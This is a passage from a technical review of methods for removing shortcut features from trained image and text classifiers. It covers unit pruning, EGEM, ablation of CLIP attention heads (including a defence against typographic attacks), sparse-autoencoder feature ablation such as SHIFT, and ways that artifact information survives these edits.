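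Qiu and colleagues then refitted the last layer on data without the shortcut correlation. In one such task, the average weight of the shortcut units fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the average weight of the valid units fell less sharply, from 1.53 to 0.57. Refitting therefore had nearly the same effect as switching the shortcut units off. When they refitted the layer on the original biased data, the shortcut units still had an average weight of 0.16.

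The evidence from photographs is less convincing. For Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird layer had large weights on 135 units and the background layer on 72, with 6 in common. For CelebA, the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in common. The researchers interpret the small overlap as a sign of separate subnetworks, but random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the 2,048 units that feed the last layer, would share about 5 units for Waterbirds and 10 for CelebA.

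These weights also form a filter, so a large weight doesn't show that its unit responds to the feature. A filter can leave out units that duplicate others, so the 72 background units may be only some of those that respond to the background. Qiu and colleagues removed only the shared units, so the experiment doesn't show what pruning all the background units would do. They also acknowledge that they assumed a complete separation in their synthetic data that real data may not have.

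### Leaving out watermark units

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet by inserting random characters into images, as in *DORA*. A unit's sensitivity is the larger of A and 1 − A, where A is its area under the curve, so units that a watermark suppresses also score high. Several networks, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, had units with a sensitivity to Chinese characters above 0.95. Class scores were also sensitive to these characters, including those for 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes.

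They then adapted DenseNet-161 to CalTech-256, another collection of everyday photographs. They kept the pretrained layers fixed, left out the units most sensitive to Chinese characters, and trained a new final layer on the remaining ones. Leaving out 0.5% of the units, about 11 out of 2,208, made the new class scores considerably less sensitive to the characters. Leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

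This precaution takes little extra work for anyone who has to train a new final layer anyway. It is less clear how well switching units off would correct an existing classifier. CalTech-256 probably doesn't link Chinese watermarks to any particular class, so the new layer probably gave little weight to the watermark units that remained, whereas a layer trained on biased images might have weighted them heavily. Bykov and colleagues also measured how well the class scores separate images with and without a watermark, which doesn't show how often a watermark changes the predicted class.

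Some newer networks may need this correction less. Bykov and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered performance on ImageNet by 10.6% on average. In *SwordBench* (2026), text watermarks did not lower DINOv2's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes. These classes included pizza, church and goldfish, which are easy to tell apart, so a harder task might reveal an effect.

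### Units named "fishing", "pink" and "purple"

Bai and colleagues used their automatic naming method to prune a ResNet-50 that classifies EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten types of land cover. They looked for words that occurred often in the names of units in layer 4, the network's last block, and removed all the units whose names contained those words. They mention no retraining after this edit.

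| Units removed | Share of the layer | Average accuracy | Classes with 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.26% | 0 |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% | 0 |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% | 6 |

Removing the "fishing" units, 853 of 2,048 channels, didn't change the accuracy of any class, even in the second decimal place. Bai and colleagues conclude that these units are irrelevant to the task. A more specific explanation is that they were inactive on satellite images. If so many units had varied from image to image and affected the class scores, removing them would almost certainly have changed at least a few borderline predictions.

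Inactivity could also explain the strange name "fishing", though Bai and colleagues don't report how active the units were. They based each unit's name on the images that activated it most, drawn from EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden. If a unit outputs zero for every image, all images tie, and the software may return the same arbitrary ones for every such unit. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish often pictured in an angler's hands, so the name may reflect the order of the files rather than anything the network detects. Measuring the units' activations on EuroSAT would settle the question.

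With the "pink" and "purple" units switched off, accuracy fell to zero for forest, herbaceous vegetation, industrial areas, pasture, residential areas, and seas and lakes. It fell less for highways (from 96% to 62%), rivers (92.8% to 76%) and annual crops (95% to 88.3%). Bai and colleagues see this as evidence of spurious correlations between these colours and the affected classes.

The experiment doesn't establish that the network used colour as a shortcut. Colour can be a valid feature of land cover, and a fall in accuracy on ordinary images shows only that the network used the units. Identifying a shortcut would require testing the network on images in which the colour no longer accompanies the class. Also, if the "fishing" units were inactive, the pink and purple units made up about half of the rest, and removing that many would probably do serious damage whatever they encoded.

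An accuracy of exactly zero in six classes also suggests that the edit shifted the class scores, because a classifier that had only lost information would still classify some of these images correctly by chance. If the pruning set the units to zero, as is usual, it removed their usual contribution to each class score. Mean ablation, which sets each unit to its average activation instead, would restore the average contributions, so comparing the two methods could separate this shift from the loss of information.

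### Training after pruning

Bai and colleagues' second experiment shows how much retraining can hide the effect of pruning. It used Tile2Vec, a ResNet-18 that turns aerial images into activations, from which a random forest (a collection of decision trees) predicts 27 types of land cover. The researchers pruned units whose names didn't resemble those of any other unit in the layer, because they expected such units to contribute little. In one version they trained a new forest after pruning, and in the other they kept the original one.

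Accuracy without pruning was 71.6%. Each cell gives the accuracy (%) after pruning the chosen units, then after pruning randomly selected ones. The shares of units pruned differ slightly between the two versions in layers 4 and 5.

| Layer | Units pruned | New forest | Original forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 71.1 / 69.3 | 51.0 / 45.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 71.5 / 69.0 | 49.5 / 47.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 71.8 / 70.1 | 70.5 / 66.6 |
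| 4 | 59%, 51% | 72.0 / 70.0 | 56.0 / 49.5 |
| 5 | 56%, 57% | 71.8 / 71.0 | 60.5 / 56.0 |

Pruning half of layer 2 lowered accuracy by 22 points with the original forest, but seemed harmless with a new forest fitted after pruning. The pruned network evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, but in a form that the original forest couldn't use. Accuracy with the new forest therefore indicates how much information survives pruning, while accuracy with the original forest indicates what happens when someone edits a classifier and deploys it without further training. Even random pruning reduced accuracy only slightly with a new forest, so high accuracy after refitting is weak evidence that the pruned units were unimportant.

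Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, found an even larger difference, though they targeted noise rather than a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise added to half of the training images, then used attribution scores to sort the images into a clean and a noisy group. They fitted a linear regression to predict an image's group from the activations of a fully connected layer. They then switched off the 15% of units with the largest coefficients and fine-tuned the network on the images they had judged clean.

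Accuracy was 69.4% before pruning, 24.2% after pruning and 80.2% after fine-tuning the whole network. When Jin and colleagues used only a quarter of the training images, pruning reduced accuracy to 10.0%, the same as a network that gives one answer for every image. They also tried four simpler ways of choosing the units, such as comparing their average activations on clean and noisy images. With the full training set, these methods gave an accuracy of 41% to 55% after pruning and 78.5% to 79.9% after fine-tuning. Final accuracy was therefore almost the same whichever units they pruned, which suggests that fine-tuning produced most of the improvement.

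Their regression may also have chosen the wrong units, because its coefficients form a filter too. This might explain why their method did the most damage before fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that the regression chose units the network needs for both clean and noisy images.

### Weakening units that clean images rarely activate

All of these methods require some idea of what to remove. Fine-pruning, a backdoor defence that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead removes the units that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. It assumes that the units that respond to a backdoor's trigger are nearly inactive when the trigger is absent.

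Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, apply similar reasoning to unknown shortcuts. They consider a user who receives a model and has a small set of images without artifacts. The predictions and heatmaps for these images look right, so SpRAy and similar methods find nothing. The model might still classify a cat as a horse if the picture has a copyright tag that usually appeared with horses in the training data.

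Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), weakens the model's response to anything that the trusted images don't show. In its simplest form, it replaces each original weight w₀ from unit i with the value w that minimises

E[aᵢ²](w − w₀)² + λw²

The average E runs over the trusted images. The first term keeps the unit's contribution on those images close to its original value, and the second penalises any reliance on the unit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

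w = cᵢw₀, with cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

All weights from unit i shrink by the same factor, so multiplying the unit's activation by cᵢ has the same effect as changing the weights. With λ = 1, a unit whose squared activation averages 9 on trusted images keeps 90% of its output, and one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. EGEM is therefore a gradual form of zero ablation. The formula gives the factors directly, so no training follows the edit.

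This version fails if a unit responds to both the artifact and something valid, because the trusted images activate it too. Linhardt and colleagues therefore propose a second version, PCA-EGEM, which first finds the principal components of the activations on trusted images. It then shrinks the deviation from the mean along each of these directions, by a factor that depends on the variance there:

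cₖ = (variance along direction k) / (variance along direction k + λ)

Directions in which the trusted images hardly vary almost disappear, as if someone had projected them out with the mean as the anchor.

In the earlier example with activations (q + n, n), q is 0 for clean images, so their activations are (n, n). If n varies enough, the first version barely changes either unit. Because clean images vary only along (1, 1), PCA-EGEM removes the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), and an artifact sample becomes (q/2 + n, q/2 + n). Projecting out the filter CAV gives the same result, but PCA-EGEM does this without using any artifact samples. It leaves clean images almost unchanged, but the part of the artifact along (1, 1) remains.

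Linhardt and colleagues tested the method on image and text data. Either none or all of the test samples contained the artifact, so relying on it couldn't improve accuracy. They report that the refined models relied much less on the hidden shortcuts and were more accurate on new data than the originals.

The method can't distinguish an artifact from a valid feature that the trusted images lack. If a clinic's images include no melanoma under a nail, the units that respond to dark streaks along a nail may seem as unnecessary as those that respond to a band-aid. λ is hard to choose for a related reason. A fall in accuracy on the trusted images can indicate that λ is too large, but there is no way to tell from those images how large it must be to suppress an artifact that none of them contains.

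## Switching off attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features

Selecting single units didn't help in DINOv2, a vision transformer in which most units seemed to respond to both the bird and the background. One can instead switch off attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features. An attention head adds its own output vector to a running total. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction that a second network learns from the activations.

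### Attention heads and the running sum

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, whose final value represents the whole image. Each layer contains an attention block and a small fully connected network (an MLP), and both add their output to the tokens instead of replacing them. The attention block has several parallel heads, each of which computes a weighted average of transformed tokens. The weights are called the head's "attention".

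In CLIP, the image embedding is therefore a sum, leaving aside some normalisation steps:

embedding = Pz₀ + Σ Phₗₖ + Σ Pmₗ

Here z₀ is the class token's starting value, hₗₖ is the output of head k in layer l, mₗ is the output of that layer's MLP, and P is a fixed matrix. A class score is the inner product of this embedding with the class's text embedding, so each head contributes a separate term to the score.

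Projection removes one direction, whichever heads contributed to it, while ablating a head removes everything that head contributes, in every direction. Suppose one head adds 3 to the background component and 1 to the bird component, and a second head adds 1 and 4, respectively. The sum is (4, 5). Projecting out the background gives (0, 5). Ablating the first head gives (1, 4), which keeps some of the background component and loses some of the bird component. Ablation works better if the artifact and a valid feature share a direction but come from different heads.

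### Removing background heads from CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured the importance of each term in CLIP's image representation by replacing it with its average over ImageNet images (*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, 2023). Replacing all the MLP terms lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and the attention layers before the last four also had little effect. In ViT-L, this left the 64 heads in the last four layers to examine.

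A head's output lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so text can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 descriptions from ChatGPT. It picks the one that accounts for the most variation in the head's output, projects out its direction, and repeats. The top descriptions for one head all named places, such as Seoul and the Arizona desert, and those for another all named letters. The researchers labelled the heads by hand and mean-ablated those that represented locations. They changed only these heads' terms in the final sum, so later layers still received the original outputs.

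The table shows the results on Waterbirds in per cent. The random control is the best of five attempts, each with ten random heads.

| Network | Worst group, no edit | Location heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

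Overall accuracy rose because half of the test images show a bird on a background that doesn't match it. Accuracy fell on images where the background does match. For waterbirds over water, it fell by one point in ViT-L (from 93.1% to 92.1%), 5.6 points in ViT-B and 7.5 points in ViT-H.

The edit also left part of the shortcut in place. In ViT-L, accuracy was still 22 points higher for landbirds over land than for landbirds over water, down from 47 points before the edit. In ViT-H, the background's influence also shrank, but the network still classified only about half of the waterbirds correctly, compared with more than 90% of the landbirds. This suggests a general tendency to predict "landbird", which removing background heads can't correct. Shifting the balance between the two class scores might have helped more.

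Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, choose the heads by their contributions to the class scores rather than by reading descriptions. They take images whose background conflicts with the bird and find the heads that contribute most. Heads that contribute more when CLIP is wrong count as spurious, and those that contribute more when it is right count as valid. The method mean-ablates the spurious heads. It also amplifies the valid ones along directions derived from GPT-4o's descriptions of the birds, much as RoboShot does for the whole embedding.

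Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The averages in the second and third rows are calculated from differences the paper reports. The last two rows show results for the projection methods of Adila and colleagues and of Chuang and colleagues, as rerun by Yeo and colleagues.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
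| Spurious heads ablated | 62.5 / 75.6 | 51.8 / 75.0 | 60.5 / 72.1 |
| Valid heads amplified | 67.3 / 73.9 | 72.9 / 83.0 | 69.7 / 75.0 |
| Both | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 / 63.0 | 70.5 / 79.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 |
| Calibrated text projection | 68.1 / 73.3 | 73.3 / 78.6 | 18.1 / 41.9 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that editing selected heads works better than editing the whole embedding. Their full method does work better for the worst group, but ablation alone gained only 7 to 13 points, compared with 18 to 28 for amplification alone. Ablation, the part of the method that removes the shortcut, beat RoboShot in ViT-B, matched it in ViT-H, and did much worse in ViT-L, where the method had selected only one spurious head.

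The choice of heads matters, since applying the full method to random heads lowered worst-group accuracy in ViT-L to 15.2%. The full method's gains were much smaller on a harder test with 1,000 possible classes and photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. There, it used the spurious heads found on Waterbirds and raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The spurious heads seem to encode the link between background and bird rather than the background itself. Ablating them reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than ablating the heads that contribute most to that task. Ablating the spurious heads could therefore suit a model that needs the background for other purposes. But for gender and occupation, the two sets of heads were the same.

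### Heads that respond to written text

Writing another object's name on a picture can make CLIP mistake the pictured object for the named one. Researchers call this a typographic attack. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention that fell on the text.

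They then removed heads in order of this score, keeping a removal only if it raised accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by one point, or after ten removals in a row that didn't help. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero while the network was running, so later layers received the changed token.

The next table gives accuracy before and after the edit, in per cent. The images come from 100 ImageNet classes, and the attacked images have the name of a wrong class written on them. In the test for the last column, CLIP chooses from a short list of words the one that appears in the image.

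| Network | Heads removed | Attacked images | Clean images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

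This is some of the best evidence for head ablation. The edit recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than a point. It also helped against real attacks written on sticky notes, raising ViT-L's accuracy on one set of 1,000 photographs from 54.4% to 71.0%. On two other sets of clean photographs, ViT-L's accuracy fell by 1.2 points for food and 1.7 points for aircraft.

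However, the last column shows that the heads had a legitimate use. Clean accuracy on ImageNet barely fell because recognising animals and objects rarely requires reading. Hufe and colleagues say that the edited models are unsuitable for tasks that depend on text.

Detecting and blurring the text in each image is simpler and worked even better. It recovered 79% to 90% of the lost accuracy and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Blurring requires running a text detector on every new image, while head ablation adds no computation after the initial search. But blurring seems a natural baseline for any artifact that can be detected and covered, and few studies of post-hoc edits include such a baseline.

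The method also worked on a CLIP model for skin lesions. Text naming the wrong diagnosis lowered the model's accuracy on ISIC2019 from 77.8% to 55.2%. Ablation raised it to 70.9%, and accuracy on images without the text was 77.5%.

Some of these heads may also respond to artifacts already present in photographs. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head attended more to the image when it contained text. It did the same for some unaltered ImageNet photographs, which Hufe and colleagues found contained watermarks and copyright tags. They didn't test whether removing the heads corrects a classifier that has learned such a watermark as a shortcut.

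The edit protects only the class token. Models that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA, also use the patch tokens, which still contain the text.

### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

A head can still have several functions, and Gandelsman and colleagues found no clear role for many of theirs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find smaller parts by splitting the activations a into many features:

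s = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d s + b_d

The encoder, Wₑ and bₑ, computes how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder, W_d and b_d, uses these values to reconstruct the activations. Training needs no labels and minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, so the network learns to use few features at a time. If vᵢ is column i of W_d, scaled to length one, and e = a − â is the reconstruction error, then

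a = b_d + Σ sᵢvᵢ + e

Ablating feature j subtracts its term and leaves everything else unchanged:

a′ = a − sⱼvⱼ

As in LEACE, the amount to subtract and the direction come from different vectors, here the encoder and the decoder. Because of the ReLU, the edit does nothing when the feature is inactive, which is similar to the artifact condition in R-ClArC. In the earlier two-unit example, ablating a band-aid feature with the direction (1, 0) could therefore correct the classification of the malignant lesion with a band-aid without changing that of the clean benign lesion that P-ClArC misclassifies.

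### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a text classifier. They made two datasets from short biographies of professors and nurses. In the ambiguous set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The balanced set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

They trained a linear classifier on the ambiguous set, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Nothing in this training set can show whether the classifier should predict profession or gender. Their correction, SHIFT, has four steps:

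1. Estimate how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set. Like the attribution estimate for units, this uses gradients, here averaged over ten points between the feature's value and zero. This step selected 67 features.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, by looking at the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
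3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies, with the features still switched off.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in per cent. The gender column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male, so 50% means that the predictions are unrelated to gender.

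| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablation alone closed 86% of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data, and 76% of the gap in worst-group accuracy. Retraining on biased data then closed most of what remained. It also made the predictions slightly less related to gender, even though it could easily have restored the shortcut. This suggests that the ablation had left little gender information that the classifier could easily use.

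The methods in the two rows with gender labels had an advantage because they used the balanced set to choose which parts to remove. Even so, removing neurons worked much worse than removing features. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons by hand too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

SHIFT works on data where the artifact direction can't be estimated in the ordinary way. In the ambiguous set, gender and profession coincide exactly, so estimating a separate gender direction would require other examples, like the synthetic prompts that Karvonen and Marks used for hiring decisions. Marks and colleagues did not test a projection estimated from them, so it is unclear how much SHIFT's features add when such examples are available.

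They also say that SHIFT needs no advance knowledge of the shortcut. The procedure doesn't, but the people who judged the features had built the datasets and knew the shortcut was gender. Someone who didn't know this might have kept some of the 55 features.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the features more efficiently by training a sparse linear classifier on all the SAE features and having a person check those with the largest weights. On the same task, it reports results similar to SHIFT's, both with and without retraining.

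### The SAEBench measure

Manual inspection takes too long when comparing many autoencoders, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the resulting measure, which they call spurious correlation removal (SCR), among the eight tests in *SAEBench*.

The test trains a linear classifier on biased data and another to predict the spurious label, such as gender. It sets the k features that most influence the second classifier to zero, then measures the first one's accuracy on balanced data without retraining it. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means that it recovered none:

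score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy without the shortcut − accuracy before)

With the figures from SHIFT, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, although SHIFT edits many layers and SCR edits only one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, mostly with k = 20. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features, did best on this measure, although it was slightly worse at reconstructing activations. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well therefore doesn't necessarily isolate a shortcut in a few features.

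The score is weaker evidence that the edit would work in a deployed model. It is calculated using only stored activations and a linear classifier, so it doesn't measure how later layers would respond. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), it also uses only two datasets. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

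### Suppressing features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to images in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They found that only 10% to 15% of the features could steer the model's output. The share was similar for neurons, but an autoencoder has far more features than the layer has neurons, so it provided thousands more steerable features.

Suppressing selected features improved results on CelebA, Waterbirds and typographic attacks, and Joseph and colleagues describe their defence against typographic attacks as the best at the time. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues edited heads in the last four. These results are compatible because an edit in a middle layer also changes what later layers compute, while Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the heads' direct contributions to the embedding.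 Hufe and colleagues compared head ablation with blurring and with a learned text prefix, but not with feature suppression, so it remains unclear whether ablating heads or suppressing features is the better defence.

### Reconstruction error and imperfect features

An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and it can contain part of the artifact. Suppose a band-aid moves the activations by 5 along some direction, and the band-aid feature accounts for 4 of that. The error contains the remaining 1. Researchers usually add the error back after switching off the feature, so that nothing else changes, and this 1 stays in the activations. Leaving out the error would remove the rest of the band-aid's effect, but also every valid detail the autoencoder missed. In a test on grammar,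 Marks and colleagues found that removing these errors from the running sum severely disrupted the model.

They reply that autoencoders will improve, and that SHIFT at least shows how much of a prediction depends on the error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) supports the first point. It trained specialised autoencoders for the same profession task, and their extra features explained some of what a general autoencoder had left in the error.

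Features can also split a concept between them, which researchers call absorption. If one concept implies another, as "blue band-aid" implies "band-aid", the penalty on active features favours one feature for blue band-aids and another for all the rest. Ablating the "band-aid" feature would then leave the shortcut fully active for blue band-aids. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work for 95% of such words and fail for an arbitrary 5%. The examples that activate a feature most can't reveal these gaps. Ablating more features helps, but each ablation may also remove something valid. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in SAEBench, so better training can probably reduce the problem.

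The opposite problem is a feature that combines two concepts. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that narrow autoencoders, which have few features, merge correlated concepts. This matters here because a shortcut is, by definition, correlated with its class. An autoencoder trained on the ISIC archive might learn one feature for "benign lesion with a band-aid", and ablating it would also remove evidence from the lesion. Training a wide autoencoder on broader data, where band-aids also appear on knees and elbows, should make this less likely. It would also take more computation, and Marks and colleagues already name the computation needed to train autoencoders as the main obstacle to using SHIFT on larger models.

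## Artifact information that survives the edit

An edit can succeed by stopping the classifier's decision from depending on the artifact, or by removing information about the artifact from the activations. Either can happen without the other, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### Dependence and presence

A decision depends on the artifact if adding only the artifact to an image can change the prediction. The artifact is present in the activations if some classifier, linear or not, can detect it from them better than chance.

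A classifier can easily encode an artifact without depending on it. Suppose one unit responds to the lesion and another to the band-aid, and the upper network gives the band-aid unit a weight of zero. The activations show whether a band-aid is present, but this information has no effect on the diagnosis. It can still be useful, since the detectors in R-ClArC need it.

For the reverse case, suppose a single unit is 1 for benign lesions and −1 for malignant ones, and a band-aid flips its sign. Adding a band-aid then reverses every diagnosis. But if half of the lesions are benign both in images with band-aids and in images without them, the unit is 1 half of the time in both groups, so nobody can detect a band-aid from its value without already knowing whether the lesion is benign or malignant.

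The natural test for whether the classifier depends on the artifact is to paste it onto images from every class and count the changed predictions. To test whether artifact information is still present, one trains a new classifier, called a probe, to detect the artifact from the edited activations. A probe can mislead because, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, valid features also predict an artifact that is correlated with the class. If the artifact and the class agree in 90% of images, a probe given only features that perfectly identify the class detects the artifact with 90% accuracy. Probing within one class avoids this problem and also detects the sign-flipping unit.

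If the artifact can't be pasted into inputs, the "spuriousness score" indirectly measures how much a classifier depends on it. The score compares the classifier's accuracy on groups where class and artifact disagree with the accuracy of a classifier trained without the shortcut on the same groups. If these accuracies are 60% and 80% respectively, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

### Directions that miss part of the artifact

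An artifact most obviously survives the edit when its direction is poorly estimated. Suppose the artifact shifts every sample's activations by the same vector, whose length is five times each unit's standard deviation, and the units are otherwise independent. With equally many clean and artifact samples, the best linear probe is 99.4% accurate before the edit.

Projecting out an estimated direction that has a cosine of 0.82 with the true one leaves 57% of the shift's length, and a new probe is still 92% accurate. The pattern CAV had this cosine for the green box in ResNet18. With a cosine of 0.41, the value for band-aids, the probe is 98.9% accurate. Removing a large share of an artifact may therefore barely reduce a probe's accuracy.

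If the upper network responds to the artifact only along the estimated direction, the projection removes all of the artifact's influence on the decision, even though the probe remains 92% accurate. If the network also responds to the artifact information that remains, the artifact still has some influence.

### Traces that a linear probe can't read

Artifact information can also survive when the difference between the means is estimated perfectly. Suppose a unit is 0 on clean samples and either 1 or −1, equally often, on artifact samples. This could happen if the unit measures contrast with the surrounding skin and band-aids are sometimes lighter and sometimes darker. The means are equal, so a linear probe gives the unit no weight and LEACE leaves it unchanged, but the unit's absolute value still separates artifact samples from clean ones perfectly.

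The upper network can compute |u| with two ordinary hidden units, because |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). Projecting out the unit's axis would remove the trace, but the pattern CAV can't be used to find the axis because its component along that axis is zero.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much information nonlinear probes can recover from text activations after erasure. They erased gender from the activations for biographies and race, as indicated by dialect, from the activations for tweets, then trained several nonlinear probes and reported the most accurate one. They tested earlier erasure methods, including some designed to resist nonlinear probes. With BERT's original weights, even after the best earlier method, the probe was 8 to 12 points more accurate than always guessing the more common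 value. The gap was 12 to 14 points when they first fine-tuned BERT for the task.

### Paths around the edit

An edit to one layer can't remove artifact information that bypasses that layer. In a simple chain of layers, everything that reaches the class scores passes through the edited layer, but many networks also have connections that skip layers. If a block adds its output to its input, editing only the output leaves the copy of the artifact in the input, while editing the sum covers both.

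Similarly, editing only the class token in a middle layer of a vision transformer leaves the artifact in the patch tokens, and later attention heads can copy it back into the class token. Karvonen and Marks addressed the equivalent problem in language models by editing every token at every layer.

In convolutional networks, an edit based on channel averages can leave the artifact at individual positions. Suppose a channel has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and a band-aid raises 20 of them by 3. The channel's average rises by about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every position restores the clean average but leaves the band-aid's positions about 2.69 too high. A later layer that takes the channel's maximum would still respond strongly. Applying the projection separately at each position avoids this if the direction fits every position.

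### Compensation after ablation

When several units carry the same information, switching off one leaves that information in the others. In some networks, later components also compensate for the ablation by changing their output.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B was switched off during factual recall, another layer increased its contribution. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for such self-repair, though earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

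Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour across several model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the effect of the missing head. They identified two mechanisms:

- **Rescaling:** the final normalisation step divides the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose the total is (6, 8), with length 10, and the ablated head contributed 3 to the first component. Before the ablation, the first component is 6/10 = 0.6 after scaling. Afterwards the total is (3, 8), with length 8.54, so the component is 0.35 instead of the 0.3 one would expect without rescaling.
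- **Less cancellation:** some later neurons normally cancel part of a head's output. When the head is gone, they cancel less, so the total changes by less than the head's own contribution.

Both studies concern language models, and neither tested removing a shortcut from an image classifier. If the same thing happens in image classifiers, it should affect ablation more than projection. After an ablation, a head that takes over can draw on information elsewhere in the running total. If a projection removes the artifact from the total at every token, later layers have nothing to restore it from. Rescaling can still occur, but it strengthens whatever remains and doesn't bring the artifact back.

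Self-repair also complicates the search for what to remove. McGrath and colleagues warn that the effect of an ablation doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works. If a second head takes over when the first is ablated, the first can seem unimportant even though it normally carries the artifact. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided self-repair by changing only the heads' terms in CLIP's final sum, which no later layer takes as input.

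### When a probe finds the wrong direction

INLP repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out its weight vector. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can leave the artifact in place and destroy valid features, even under conditions that seem ideal for the probe. They make three main assumptions:

- Separate units represent the artifact and the class.
- The artifact units alone are enough to detect the artifact perfectly.
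- Among the images closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only those units, the class units also predict the artifact.

The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Giving the class units some weight increases the margin because they help to separate those examples. The probe therefore uses these units even though they don't improve its accuracy.

The table below illustrates the consequence with invented numbers. The first unit responds to the band-aid and the second to the lesion. The upper network uses only the second unit, so it doesn't rely on the shortcut. Positive values mean "benign". The last four columns give the network's score before any edit and after each of three edits. For LEACE, class and artifact agree in 90% of the images, and half of the images have a band-aid.

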